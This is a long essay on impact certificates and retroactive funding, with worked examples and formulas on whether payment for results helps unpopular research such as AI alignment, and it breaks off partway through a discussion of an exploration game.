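# Impact certificates and retroactive funding as incentives for contrarian research

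## What are impact certificates and retroactive funding?

Retroactive funding is money that a funder pays for existing work based on its results. An impact certificate is a share in any retroactive payment a project later receives. The people behind a project can sell certificates early to fund the work, and the buyers hope to resell them at a profit. Supporters have suggested combining the two for malaria programmes, free software and AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

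Both ideas reverse the order of an ordinary prospective grant, in which a foundation reads a plan, guesses whether the work will succeed, and pays before anyone knows. If the guess is wrong, the foundation bears the loss, while the researcher has at least drawn a salary. Prospective grants therefore depend heavily on forecasts that many funders are poorly placed to make. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* (2022), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has run a grants programme, describes a generous person who knows little epidemiology but has to decide which diseases to attack and how. This person has no easy way to consult the world's epidemiologists, let alone the economists and political scientists who might also know something useful. Very large foundations employ such experts and still aren't always confident.

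A retroactive funder only has to work out which projects succeeded. Alexander thinks this is much easier than predicting which ones will, and gives penicillin as an obvious success and flying cars as an obvious failure. But researchers have to pay rent before they have results, so those without savings can't work for a year in the hope of being paid at the end.

Certificates are meant to fill that gap by bringing in an investor, who pays for the project early in return for certificates and loses the money if no funder buys them. An impact market is the whole arrangement, in which researchers sell certificates to investors who hope to resell them to a retroactive funder.

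### One project, three ways of paying

Suppose a researcher, Mara, wants to spend six months on an odd idea for detecting when a language model conceals information. She needs $50,000 for living costs and computing, and she applies to a foundation in January. If the foundation approves her application, it gives her $50,000 and pays nothing more, whether or not the idea works.

Suppose instead that the foundation says no. Mara divides the claim on any future reward into 100 certificates and finds an investor who likes the idea and buys 50 of them at $1,000 each. That covers her costs. It also values the project at $100,000, the price of all 100 certificates at $1,000 each. Mara keeps the other 50.

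Two years later her method works and other researchers use it. A retroactive funder, which could be the same foundation that turned her down, decides the result is worth $300,000 and buys every certificate at $3,000. The investor receives $150,000 and so does Mara. If the method had failed, no funder would have bought the certificates. The investor would have lost $50,000, the foundation would have spent nothing, and Mara would have had six months' pay and some worthless certificates.

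She could also do without the investor, live on her savings and hope. The table shows each party's gain or loss after costs.

| Outcome | Prospective grant | Retroactive funding alone | Retroactive funding with certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The work fails | Foundation loses $50,000 | Mara loses $50,000 | Investor loses $50,000 |
| The work succeeds and the funder pays for it | Foundation has spent $50,000; Mara breaks even | Funder spends $300,000; Mara gains $250,000 | Funder spends $300,000; Mara gains $150,000, the investor $100,000 |
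| The work succeeds and no funder pays for it | Foundation has spent $50,000; Mara breaks even | Mara loses $50,000 | Investor loses $50,000 |

The bottom row matters most for unusual research. For an investor, a success that nobody rewards is as bad as a failure. The investor therefore needs to estimate both the chance that the idea works and the recognition probability, which is the chance that a retroactive funder notices a real success, agrees that it is one and pays for it. Prospective grants don't carry this second risk, because the funder pays before the research is done.

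The $300,000 is much more than a $50,000 grant because the funder pays nothing for failures, so the price of a success has to make up for what investors lose on them. Investors will often lose money. Alexander warns on Astral Codex Ten that the default outcome for someone who buys certificates is to lose everything, while someone who buys ordinary shares can expect to hold steady or do better on average.

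If Mara needed the full $50,000 and had only small investors, each would worry about paying into a project that then stalled half-funded. Alexander's remedy is an assurance contract, as used by Kickstarter, in which investors' pledges bind only once they add up to the whole sum. Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, describes a working system of this kind in *Impact certificates*. Investors bid at auction, and nobody pays unless the bids reach the project's minimum. For legal reasons, though, they can't cash out their profits as they could in the textbook story. They can only give them to charity, so Mara's investor would have to donate the $100,000 profit on the original $50,000. This still rewards good judgement with more influence over where charitable money goes, but that is a much weaker incentive than the one that draws people into venture capital.

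### Where the ideas came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a proposal for certificates of impact in November 2014, according to the bibliography of the wiki entry *Certificate of impact*. The next year, he and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, tried the idea in a scheme they called the impact purchase. In *$10k of experimental EA funding* (2015), they offered $10,000 in ten rounds of $1,000 for completed projects with a significant long-term humanitarian impact. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.)

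Sellers had to name the smallest sum for which they would be willing to undo the good their project had done. This made them price the impact itself, whereas they would have accepted any amount if simply offered free money. An auction then combined their asking prices with the buyers' own estimates of impact. Ben Kuhn described the auction from the seller's side in *Explaining impact purchases* (2015). His asking price affected only whether a sale took place, not how much he received, so he had no reason to exaggerate it.

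Kuhn was one of two sellers in the opening round, which drew eight submissions. Christiano and Grace reported in *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) that they paid $600 for half of his blog post on whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties to mark the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel with a following in the movement. Those prices value the post at $1,200 and the party organising at about $13,300.

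The reasoning behind the party purchase illustrates how buyers judge finished work. About 1,300 people had attended. The buyers guessed that each extra attendee was worth $15 in later donations to causes they cared about, and gave Habryka a quarter of the credit, which comes to $4,875. They used such figures only to rank projects against each other. They could check the attendance against event listings, but the $15 was a guess built on other guesses, and the quarter was a judgement about how much central organisation had mattered. Hindsight had removed only the uncertainty about whether the parties would happen and draw a crowd.

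The buyers declined to evaluate three of the eight submissions. One was for teaching at a summer programme, where Christiano's own involvement was a complication and the seller's contribution was hard to separate from everyone else's. Another was for getting papers translated into Portuguese, and the buyers could not separate the value of arranging this from the value of the translating itself. The third was for mentoring promising people, whose value seemed too hard to assess. The buyers did evaluate the submission closest to alignment theory, a thesis chapter defending a view about the complexity of human values, but did not buy it because they judged it somewhat less cost-effective than other submissions at the price its author wanted.

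*Impact Purchase* (2015) describes the second round, in which the buyers spent the whole $1,000 on one-seventieth of the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne, at a valuation of $70,000. They mostly held off on projects whose effects had not yet appeared, such as those that might lead people to act differently in future. By December they had distributed $5,000 of the planned $10,000. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) announced a simpler process for the remainder. It dropped the auction, which was meant to keep sellers honest, because the auction had required too much effort from both sides. Christiano guessed that blog posts and other self-contained pieces of writing would be the most promising candidates.

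This round supports only limited conclusions. Two people with $1,000 to spend can't devote a week to assessing a mentor, and *Impact purchase first round results* acknowledges that evaluation had to be quick to be worth doing. The buyers expected to improve with practice and with similar projects to compare. A larger budget would probably have led them to buy some of the submissions they set aside, but it's not clear that it would have helped them decide who deserved credit for a translation. Because the scheme set out to buy finished work from the people who had done it, it mainly tested whether buyers could judge results and offered little evidence on whether investors would back a project at the start.

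Kuhn also noticed a weakness that any such scheme has to overcome. He argued that the buyers were really getting an incentive for him to do more things they would want to buy, rather than half a blog post. If they stopped buying at the end of the year and nobody replaced them, the incentive would stop too, because a promise of retroactive money motivates people only while they believe it will last.

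The idea returned in 2021 with a richer sponsor, Optimism, which runs a network on top of the Ethereum blockchain and depends on free software that has no business model. Optimism's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* (2021), with a section by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, starts from the observation that the founders and early backers of a start-up put up with years of risk because they may one day sell their shares. People who build public goods have no comparable exit. The proposal was to create one by paying for work after it had proved useful, on Buterin's principle that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful".

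The payer would be a "results oracle", an organisation that votes on which projects have already provided value. Buterin suggested starting with perhaps 20 to 50 hand-picked, technically skilled contributors. The oracle could pay a person or team directly, split a reward among contributors according to a fixed table, or buy project tokens, which are effectively impact certificates. If the oracle decides that a project deserves $X and the project has N tokens, it places a standing offer to buy any of them at $X/N. In Mara's case, that is $300,000/100, or $3,000 per token. This offer sets a minimum price for the tokens. If the oracle later concludes that the project was worth more, it can raise its offer, so anyone who expects this has a reason to buy tokens beforehand. Trading therefore produces a running forecast of what the oracle will pay.

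A token holder earns money by predicting the oracle's verdict, which can differ from the truth about the project.

Optimism committed the profits from ordering transactions on its network to experiments in retroactive funding. In October 2021, 22 badgeholders, who vote on how Optimism splits its retroactive money, divided $1 million among 58 projects (Buterin, *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, 2021). Larger rounds followed, and other blockchain projects copied the method. In *Retroactive Funding*, Kevin Owocki (2026) calls retroactive funding the most widely adopted new mechanism in public goods funding. He was writing for Gitcoin, which has an interest in the subject, but he is frank about the unsolved problems, which he lists as a bias towards established projects, the quality of evaluation, and the timing of cash flow.

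Alexander's 2022 essay took the theory as given and considered the decisions needed before opening a market. One was whether an investor who buys all the certificates in a village water pump may claim to have built it. Alexander saw that this would infuriate people, and considered selling only the credit for funding a project while the builder kept the credit for building it. He was "extremely split" on whether founders should get rich, since large rewards would attract talent but also turn charitable money into private profit. A lawyer told him that certificates were unregistered securities, which in the United States meant selling only to accredited investors, roughly people who earn more than $200,000 a year. He tried a small version first. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* set up a $20,000 round for forecasting projects on Manifund, in which investors would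 pay first and a funder would buy the best results some months later.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

As Alexander says, retroactive funding without investors is close to a prize. Announcing that one will reward good things afterwards may encourage "a few marginal people" to do cheap things they might have done anyway. It differs from a prize for a problem the sponsor names in advance, because a retroactive funder can pay for a result that nobody had thought to request. With a problem named in advance, however, contestants know what they must deliver.

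In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a specified product, typically a vaccine, at an agreed price if a company develops it. The funder must describe the product before it exists, which is feasible for a vaccine against a known disease but much less feasible for a new idea about how AI systems might go wrong.

Impact certificates are probably most similar to social impact bonds. As Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unusual funding models* explains, investors pay for a service up front, and a donor or government agrees to repay them with a premium that depends on how much good the service does. Here too the payer commits before the work begins, whereas someone who buys a certificate from Mara may have no such promise from anyone.

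### Contrarian research

In the standard example of an impact market, described on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines having a plan to end malaria in Senegal for $1 million that ordinary foundations fail to appreciate. Investors with a background in biotechnology buy all the shares. The plan works, and the foundations judge its benefits to be worth $5 million and pay the investors that amount, five times what they invested. The plan could go ahead because the investors believed in it, whereas a grant would have required convincing the foundations first.

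Contrarian research here means research that most funders in a field rate below their bar for support, but that the researcher or a few backers rate above it. If funders have any skill at all, the proposals they reject are worse on average than those they accept, so unpopularity is not evidence of merit. But a rejection is only weak evidence against a proposal. Alexander was able to fund only 38 of 656 applications in one round of his grants, and some of the other 618 were probably worthwhile. A useful funding scheme would have to find the good minority of rejected proposals, because simply moving more money to rejected ideas would mostly fund bad research.

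Investors in Alexander's example get their money back because anyone can see that malaria has gone from Senegal. Plenty of valuable work has no such visible result, such as lobbying that prevents a pandemic. He considers letting funders publish fixed prices, such as $1,000 for every life saved, which would give investors certainty, but concludes that this suits only "highly legible" projects. For AI alignment he suggests looser guidelines, perhaps $500,000 for an insight about as important as certain named earlier ones and $100,000 for a minor one. But he expects that any such list would either leave the funder improvising or subtly discourage unusual work that doesn't fit the usual measure. A contrarian alignment result is likely to fit poorly. The people best placed to compare it with earlier insights may be the ones who thought it a bad idea at the start, and an investor who foresees this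 will not buy the certificate.

Paying for results might help contrarian research, because a project needs only one early backer and its critics can change their minds once they see what it produced. Or it might favour work whose value an outsider can judge soon and easily, such as a tool with many users or a well-attended event. Most of the trials so far have paid for software, forecasting and community projects, where how valuable a project looks is often close to how valuable it is. In alignment the two can differ widely, and whether retroactive funding helps contrarian work there depends largely on whether funders can tell a sound unpopular result from an unsound one.

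## When would payment for results make a rejected research idea worth backing?

Payment for results can help a rejected idea when the funder has misjudged its chance of working, but it helps much less when the funder and researcher disagree about what success would be worth.

A funder refuses a project if p_f × V is less than C, where p_f is the funder's estimate of the chance of success, V is what a success would be worth to the funder, and C is the project's cost. An investor with a higher estimate, p_i, can pay the cost, take the certificates and collect V if the project works. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, a call for proposals that offered rejected applicants a place on Manifund's market, gives this as the motivating idea.

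Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of that round, gave an example. Bob has a project that costs $10 and will be worth $100 if it succeeds, but the funder thinks it has only a 1% chance of success. The funder values it at $1, so it refuses to fund it. An investor who thinks the chance is 20% values the project at $20 and should buy.

Suppose there are a hundred projects like Bob's, and investors back all of them for a total of $1,000. If the investors are right, about 20 succeed and the funder pays $2,000. If the funder is right, one succeeds and the funder pays the investors $100 for something worth $100 to it, whereas grants to all hundred would have cost it $1,000. The scheme then shifts the $900 loss from the funder to the investors, but ninety-nine researchers have still spent their time on projects that failed.

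It matters who pays, because investors who double their money have more to invest next time and those who lose 90% of it have less. Over several rounds, the money should move towards people who can spot what funders miss. But a project needs only one buyer, who will tend to be the person with the most optimistic estimate. If fifty people look at Bob's project and their guesses scatter around a true chance of 1%, the few who guess above 10% will buy, and they will be wrong. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse.

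### Which disagreements a success can settle

When the market opened in March 2024, Alexander explained it on Astral Codex Ten with an imaginary proposal to spend $50,000 lobbying for an animal rights law in Norway. In the example, he has nothing against animal rights but turns the proposal down because he thinks the lobbying will fail. Two investors pay $25,000 each and the law passes, which settles whether he was wrong. An animal charity that would have spent up to $75,000 to get such a law then buys the certificates for that amount, and each investor makes a 50% profit.

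Among real proposals, Alexander declined a study of psychosis in people with a rare genetic syndrome because he doubted that understanding the syndrome would help many people. He also declined a plan to convert hybrid cars into generators for use after a global collapse, because success might mean only that one inventor knew how to do it. He could expect both projects to go as planned and still see little value in them. To be paid, an investor would have to change Alexander's mind about V, and completing the project wouldn't do that by itself. Alexander said he would buy the generator certificates if someone could spread the knowledge to ordinary communities of survivors, which would be a different and harder project.

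Disagreements in alignment are often of this kind. Someone sceptical of a mathematical theory of agents may expect the theorem to be proved and doubt only that it is relevant to real AI systems. The proof then gives the sceptic no reason to pay, and an investor who correctly predicted it loses the whole stake.

Other alignment proposals reached the 2024 market because the grantmaker had no firm opinion. In Astral Codex Ten's call for proposals, Alexander wrote that he hesitated to fund AI safety, partly because he found it hard to judge and partly because of possible conflicts of interest, so he expected more of it to end up with investors. A refusal on those grounds is almost no evidence of a project's chance of success, and it leaves an informed investor the most room to do better than the grantmaker.

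### Why results can persuade where proposals fail

*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) gives the contrarian argument a mathematical form. It is about grant panels, which judge work before it happens (ex ante), and journals, which judge it afterwards (ex post). In its model, an experiment is valuable to the extent that it changes what people believe. The experiment's expected value is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the value of the change in belief it would cause.

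Whether a rejected idea is worth backing depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate its expected value. A researcher who hopes to publish uses her own beliefs to predict the outcome and her peers' beliefs to predict how much it will surprise them, while reviewers of a proposal use their own beliefs for both.

Suppose an experiment would settle whether a claim is true. The researcher gives the claim a 90% chance of being true, and her peers give it 10%. Under one of the scoring rules in the paper, learning the truth is worth the square of the difference between the old belief and the truth. For her peers, that is 0.81 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. The researcher therefore expects the experiment to be worth 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.73, to her peers. They expect it to be worth 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If everyone had given the claim a 50% chance, they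 would all value the experiment at 0.25. So a panel of her peers would much rather fund a test of a 50% claim than the test of the unpopular claim that she strongly prefers.

But few experiments settle a question. With the noise that Gross and Bergstrom assume in their numerical example, a typical result in favour of a true claim multiplies the odds on it by about seven. A reader who began at 50% moves to 88%, and one who began at 10% moves to 45%. A reader who began at 1% reaches only 7%, and will probably call the result a fluke. Researchers in the model therefore avoid questions that their peers consider closed, even if they strongly disagree with them. Similarly, the more certain retroactive funders were that an idea was wrong, the stronger the result they will probably need before they pay for it.

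Some evidence suggests that real panels disfavour risk. Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025) gives the abstract of a study of more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2015. The agency renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates on each of four measures of risk, including how far investigators had moved from their own earlier work and how much they stood out from their field. This only partly supports the case for paying for results afterwards. Reviewers of a renewal can see what the first grant produced as well as the plan for the next one, so some of the penalty may have come from people who had already seen results.

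### What an investor has to believe

Bob's investor needed only a better estimate of the chance of success. A real investor also has to allow for the recognition probability, q, and for a wait of T years, during which the money could have earned a return of d per year elsewhere. An investor who buys all the certificates for the cost of the project should go ahead only if

p_i × q × V / (1 + d)^T > C

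If the researcher keeps some certificates, the valuation replaces C. Mara's investor bought at a valuation of $100,000, although her work cost $50,000. With a reward of $300,000 two years later and a discount rate of 10%, that investor needs p_i × q to exceed roughly 40%. If $50,000 had bought all the certificates, 20% would have been enough. A researcher who wants to keep a larger share of the reward therefore needs a more confident backer.

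Alexander's warnings to investors on Astral Codex Ten list most of the ways in which recognition can fail:

- The funders might not find a project interesting. There were only five of them, most with narrow remits, so a project might have one or two possible buyers.
- He would not buy certificates that he valued at less than half their starting price, so a modest success could pay nothing.
- He might stop running grant rounds, or his partners might have less money.
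- New applications might be so good that they won the money instead.

If a project faces four such hurdles, and has an 85% chance of clearing each, q is already down to 52%.

The table compares two hypothetical projects that cost $100,000 each. The funder has refused the unpopular one because it thinks the project has a 5% chance of success, while the investor thinks the chance is 20%.

| | Unpopular idea | Easily judged tool |
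| --- | --- | --- |
| Value if it succeeds (V) | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Investor's estimate of success (p_i) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected value of the work (p_i × V) | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Recognition probability (q) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Years until payment (T) | 3 | 1 |
| Worth to the investor today, at d = 10% | about $75,000 | about $130,000 |
| Investor's expected gain or loss | –$25,000 | +$30,000 |

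The unpopular idea goes unfunded even though the investor estimates that it does more good. The delay in payment is part of the reason, but the chance of recognition, q, matters more. If the funder paid as soon as the work succeeded, the idea would be worth exactly $100,000 to the investor, who would only break even. If the wait stayed at three years but q rose to 0.95, the idea would be worth about $143,000, more than the tool. With that wait, the investor needs q to be at least 0.67 to back the idea at all.

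These figures assume an investor who cares only about money, but many buyers of impact certificates are motivated partly by charity. Manifund required them to give their profits to charity. Someone who would have donated $50,000 to the unpopular idea anyway needs to recover only the other $50,000, so an expected $75,000 is more than enough. Selling certificates to such donors may be the most realistic way to finance contrarian work with them, but it depends on finding donors who already believe in the idea, which a profit-seeking market was supposed to make unnecessary.

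Investigating a project also costs money, which the formula leaves out. Manifund's retrospective, *what happened to impact markets*, lists scarce investor attention and coordination costs among the reasons small markets weren't worth the complication. An outsider can check a tool's user numbers in an afternoon, but an expert might need a week to assess an unorthodox alignment proposal that specialists have already rejected, and with $5,000 at stake, no plausible profit would pay for that week.

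Long delays are a particular problem because supporters often recommend certificates for slow research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which proposes markets where AI systems trade research ideas and data, suggests using certificates for fields such as pure mathematics and foundational biology, where decades can pass between an idea and its application. At 10% a year, $1 million paid in twenty years is worth about $149,000 today. After a twenty-year wait, the unpopular idea in the table would need a payment of $6.7 million to break even. Its investor could sell the certificate sooner, but the buyer would also discount for the remaining years. The paper acknowledges that retroactive funding can't fully replace grants, since laboratories have to pay for experiments immediately, and that nobody yet has an objective way to measure an idea's impact over time.

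In the model in *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), both kinds of funding can also be useful. A funder with a limited budget can reduce the cost of research beforehand or reward results afterwards. No mixture of the two achieves everything the funder wants. The funder must either accept less novelty than is ideal or use prizes, and the better choice depends on the circumstances.

The 2024 round planned to judge projects after about a year, which a commenter called Jason questioned under Manifund's announcement, *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*. One applicant wanted money for a postgraduate degree, whose effects might take five or ten years to become clear. Another wanted to distribute books, and Jason doubted that even twenty years would show what good they had done. Investors in such projects would only be guessing how grantmakers would feel a year later with much the same information. Manifund's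 organiser replied that a lot can happen in a year. The student might fail to get a place or might publish excellent research, and the books might reach their readers or never appear. Investors who want returns also have a reason to pick the projects whose prospects will become clearest within the year. That is a fair defence of the market, but it also means that money goes towards work that can be judged quickly.

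### How much should a success fetch?

The calculations so far assume that the funder pays the full value of a success. Manifund's explanation of certificates makes the same assumption. In its example, a team asks for $5,000 to build a pandemic forecasting model, investors fund it at a valuation of $6,000, and a foundation that considers the finished model worth $18,000 pays that amount.

The 2024 round had different rules. According to Astral Codex Ten, funders would divide the grant they would have made in advance by the chance of success. Suppose the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other catastrophes, would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well. If it went well, the fund would pay $40,000 for the certificates. If half of such conferences succeed, paying $40,000 for each success costs the same as giving $20,000 to all of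 them, so the fund gets its usual value for money.

This works for proposals the funder would have accepted. With a rejected proposal there is no grant to divide, so the rule sets no price. Dividing the project's cost by the funder's estimate of its chance of success instead gives too high a price. Bob's project cost $10 and the funder gave it a 1% chance, so the funder would owe $1,000 for something worth $100. The price exceeds the value for every project that a funder was right, on its own estimates, to refuse, because if p_f × V is less than C, then V is less than C / p_f.

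The rule works if it starts from the most the funder would have paid in advance, even if that would not have covered the costs. For Bob's project that is $1, and $1 divided by 1% is $100, which is the full value. So for contrarian work, dividing by the chance of success gives either no usable price or the same price as paying full value.

An investor who gives Bob a 20% chance might accept a smaller payment, because they would break even at $50 before any allowance for delay or recognition. Any price between $50 and $100 then leaves both sides better off.

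Alexander works through a similar bargain on Astral Codex Ten. In his example, malaria projects cost $1 million each, a quarter of them succeed, and a success is worth $5 million. The funder would spend an average of $4 million per success by backing projects itself, while an investor who picks winners half the time would spend only $2 million. They should agree on a price between those two figures. The funder won't pay the full $5 million because it could back malaria projects itself. But it has already decided not to back a project like Bob's, so the upper limit for that project rises to the full value of a success. Contrarian successes should therefore fetch relatively high prices, if the funder recognises them at all.

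### Who keeps the surplus?

Stein-Perlman's more general complaint about the 2024 market was that funders lose their surplus to investors. Suppose Alice has a project that costs $1 and will predictably be worth $10 to funders. With an ordinary grant, a funder pays $1 and gets $10 of value, a surplus of $9. On the market, the first investor to read and understand her proposal pays the $1 and later collects $10 from the funder, who is left with no surplus. Alice could get the $9 herself by covering the $1 and keeping her certificates.

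Rachel Weinberg, who wrote the code for Manifund's first site, replied that the funders had agreed to divide by the chance of success, so they would keep their usual surplus. Stein-Perlman thought this would solve the problem, but noticed that it conflicted with Manifund's $18,000 example. He then used Bob's project to show where the rule failed. Weinberg answered that the funder should pay Bob's investor $100. If the funder's 1% estimate was accurate, 99 out of 100 such projects would fail and cost it nothing, so it would spend no more in expectation than it does on grants. She added that each funder might handle such cases differently. Stein-Perlman objected that paying $100 for $100 of value still left no surplus, and that investors might reasonably count on one rule and then find that the funder had used a less generous one.

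Jason pointed out that Alexander's grants programme had already rejected these proposals, which implied that it did not expect to lose any surplus by leaving them to investors. An investor who made a profit would have predicted a project's value better than the programme had, as later judged by the programme itself. Jason doubted that many investors could do this, but thought that funders were safe as long as they had first pick.

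For contrarian research I think Jason has the better of the argument.

Nobody was going to give Bob $10 and keep the $90 surplus, so his investor takes nothing the funder would otherwise have had. The complaint is stronger against a market that includes projects everyone already likes.

Stein-Perlman also pointed out that Alice could cheat by writing a deliberately bad proposal, getting rejected, paying the $1 herself and selling the project for $10 if it succeeded. Jason agreed that manipulation was a concern, and suggested screening projects before listing them and letting funders refuse to buy from anyone who seemed to have cheated. But a contrarian who explains an idea badly and funds it alone looks much like Alice, and each extra ground for refusing payment lowers the recognition probability for honest sellers too.

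Jason suggested a compromise in which the funder repays the investment in full and then shares the rest. If the rest were split equally, Bob's investor would receive $10 plus half of the remaining $90, or $55. The investor would then need to see at least an 18% chance of success, compared with 10% under full payment. Someone who put the chance at 15% would turn down a project that was worth doing by their own estimate. Stein-Perlman had this kind of waste in mind when objecting to the compromise.

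Linch, another participant, had discussed the design at length with Alexander and worried more about the investors, who seemed to be taking extra risk without extra reward. Linch also observed that if a market with an unsound design failed, it would be hard to tell whether the design or the whole idea was to blame.

Paying for results could become expensive in alignment research. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that a reviewer of his plans mentioned an excellent AI safety researcher who earned an ordinary six-figure salary, though big foundations might consider the work worth $10 million a year. Paying full value would multiply the cost of this person's research more than tenfold without producing any more of it. To prevent this, Alexander sketched an auction in which investors compete by accepting a smaller share. Suppose a project costs $1 million and its results are worth $5 million.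 One investor might offer the $1 million for 25% of the certificates and another for 21%. The second investor wins and eventually receives $1.05 million, while the founder keeps the other 79% as moral credit and can't sell it. The auction needs at least two investors who want the same project, but a contrarian idea may have only one, who has no reason to accept a small share.

### Will the buyer pay?

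Once the work exists, a funder can enjoy its benefits without paying for them. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that, unless funders announce their terms beforehand, they have an incentive to find a flimsy excuse to keep the money for future projects. A funder that wants investors to return has a reason to pay fairly. But Alexander, the blog's author, notes that the employee who sets the price may get credit for keeping costs down and no blame for the slow damage to investors' trust.

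The commitments behind the 2024 round were loose. Astral Codex Ten's call for proposals said the potential buyers had "expressed interest" and negotiations with one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were ongoing. It advised anyone who didn't trust the funders' estimates to stay away.

A funder can set aside a fixed sum, but investors may then buy more certificates than it can cover, as Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten. If a funder promises $1 million and investors buy $1 million of certificates, they break even on average. If others then buy $9 million more, the average investor gets back ten cents on the dollar. Capping sales at $1 million prevents this but also limits how much work the market can finance. A very large foundation could promise to buy everything good enough, but a more cautious new director might then buy a third fewer projects, and investors would get less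 back for reasons unrelated to their choices. Alexander's ideal is many funders with open-ended commitments.

Having many funders would particularly help unpopular ideas, provided the funders think independently. Suppose five funders each have a 20% chance of recognising the unpopular idea in the table. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one pays is 67%, just enough for the investor to break even. If all five share the same advisers and opinions, the chance stays at 20%. Alexander expects funders in effective altruism to be closer to this second case, since they are tightly knit and start from similar values. A binding promise to spend the money would remove the risk that they have none left, but it wouldn't ensure that they considered an unpopular result a success.

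In 2025 a commenter proposed a much larger commitment. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, had invited applications for about $40 million in grants, and the commenter asked whether it had considered promising retroactive payments for useful alignment progress instead. Under the proposal, anyone could apply for payment for work done from 2025 onwards. Very good results would earn large payments, so that researchers would not avoid long shots, and investors could fund projects in return for a share.

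Suppose the foundation spent all $40 million on projects like the unpopular idea in the table. One in ten would both succeed and gain recognition, so each payment would have to be about $1.33 million to cover the other nine projects and the three-year wait. The money would fund 30 payments, enough to support 300 projects, whereas grants could have supported 400. If the foundation earned 10% a year while it waited, it would have $53 million to spend and could also support 400. The choice would then depend on whether investors picked better projects than the foundation. A funder that overlooks half of all good unpopular work can still attract investors to it, but in this example it would have to pay $1.33 million for each success it recognised, when it valued a success at only $1 million.

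### Work that would have happened anyway

Under that proposal, Open Philanthropy would also have received claims from researchers who already had salaries and would have done the same work without the promise. If three-quarters of the successes a funder buys would have happened anyway, paying $100 for each one means spending $400 for every additional success. Grants have this problem too, but a grantmaker can at least ask applicants what they will do without the grant. A retroactive funder has to judge this after the project has succeeded, when the seller has every reason to say the money was essential.

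Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that one way to start a market is to hand out retroactive prizes until investors come to expect them. He thinks this would probably work, but it would take a long time and reward many projects that didn't need the money. Early prizes for work that people finished before hearing of the scheme can't have motivated that work, so their benefit is in persuading investors that later prizes will come.

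Rejected projects should be more likely to depend on payment for results, since a researcher who has failed to get a grant is more likely to need other money. If an investor also paid before the work began, that is further evidence that the project depended on it. Neither the rejection nor the investment is conclusive, because Mara might have found another foundation or worked on her idea in the evenings, and the researchers most convinced of an unpopular idea are often the most willing to pursue it unpaid.

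A funder could limit the scheme to graduates of a single fellowship, for example, so that it knew who had heard the promise and could ask what they had planned to do. The scheme would then be close to an ordinary prize, and would exclude outsiders with unusual ideas. The funder could instead pay only if an investor had bought certificates before the work started. Researchers who didn't need the money would then have a reason to sell a few certificates to a friend, and the funder would have to check whether the sale had paid for any of the work.

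## Does carrying the risk make researchers bolder or more cautious?

Under retroactive funding, a researcher without an investor carries the whole risk of a project, which can make them either bolder or more cautious. Bold projects become more attractive if a funder pays a large sum for a rare success and little for a modest one. But a researcher who needs a salary can't afford a project that will probably earn nothing, and so has good reason to pick a safe one.

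Some evidence suggests that carrying risk makes researchers bolder. *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) reports a field experiment with a large life sciences company. Some participants competed for a winner-takes-all prize, and others for the same total sum shared among the ten best innovations. The single prize produced significantly more novel work, and teams responded more strongly than individuals. But both groups competed for prizes, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people have to live without pay until the judges decide.

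*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) uses computer simulations of a scientific community in which approaches that earn labs more credit spread. The more credit a risky success earned, the more likely risk-taking was to spread. But risky labs that can't find support or get published have fewer chances to earn that credit.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), a study of biomedicine and chemistry, found that scientists avoid most opportunities for high-risk work. Winners of 137 prizes used rare, risky strategies more often than the typical scientist. A list of winners leaves out everyone who took the same risks and won nothing, so researchers can't use it to judge whether the risks are worth taking.

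For a researcher with little money, a risky project may not be worth taking on, even if funders pay generously for success. Suppose Mara has no investor, but her savings will cover a year of work and leave her with $10,000. She can choose a safe project with a 90% chance of earning $80,000 from a retroactive funder, or her odd idea, with a 10% chance of earning $800,000. The safe project earns $72,000 on average and the odd idea $80,000.

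Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. If Mara's utility is the square root of her wealth in dollars, her expected utilities are:

- Safe project: 0.9 × √90,000 + 0.1 × √10,000 = 280
- Odd idea: 0.1 × √810,000 + 0.9 × √10,000 = 180

She picks the safe project. The odd idea is worth no more to her than $22,400 in cash, and the funder would have to offer about $3.6 million for a success before she chose it. Someone with the same attitude to risk but $2 million in the bank would narrowly prefer the odd idea at the original price.

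Needing cash is a separate problem from disliking risk. If Mara's savings run out after four months, she can't finish the work even if the risk doesn't bother her.

### Manso's contract for exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (2011), by the economist Gustavo Manso, models how an employer should pay a worker to try a new method. In each of two periods, the worker can use a familiar method, try a new one or shirk. The employer sees only whether each period ends in success or failure. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success shows that it is better than the familiar one.

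Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, turned this model into a game. A player prospects for gold twice, choosing between two mountains each time. One yields 100 nuggets half the time. The other either yields 100 nuggets every time, which has a 35% chance, or is always empty. Two attempts on the first mountain yield 100 nuggets on average. A player who tries the second mountain first and switches if it is empty averages 102.5. Exploring is therefore slightly better overall, but in the first round it yields 35 nuggets on average, compared with 50 on the first mountain.

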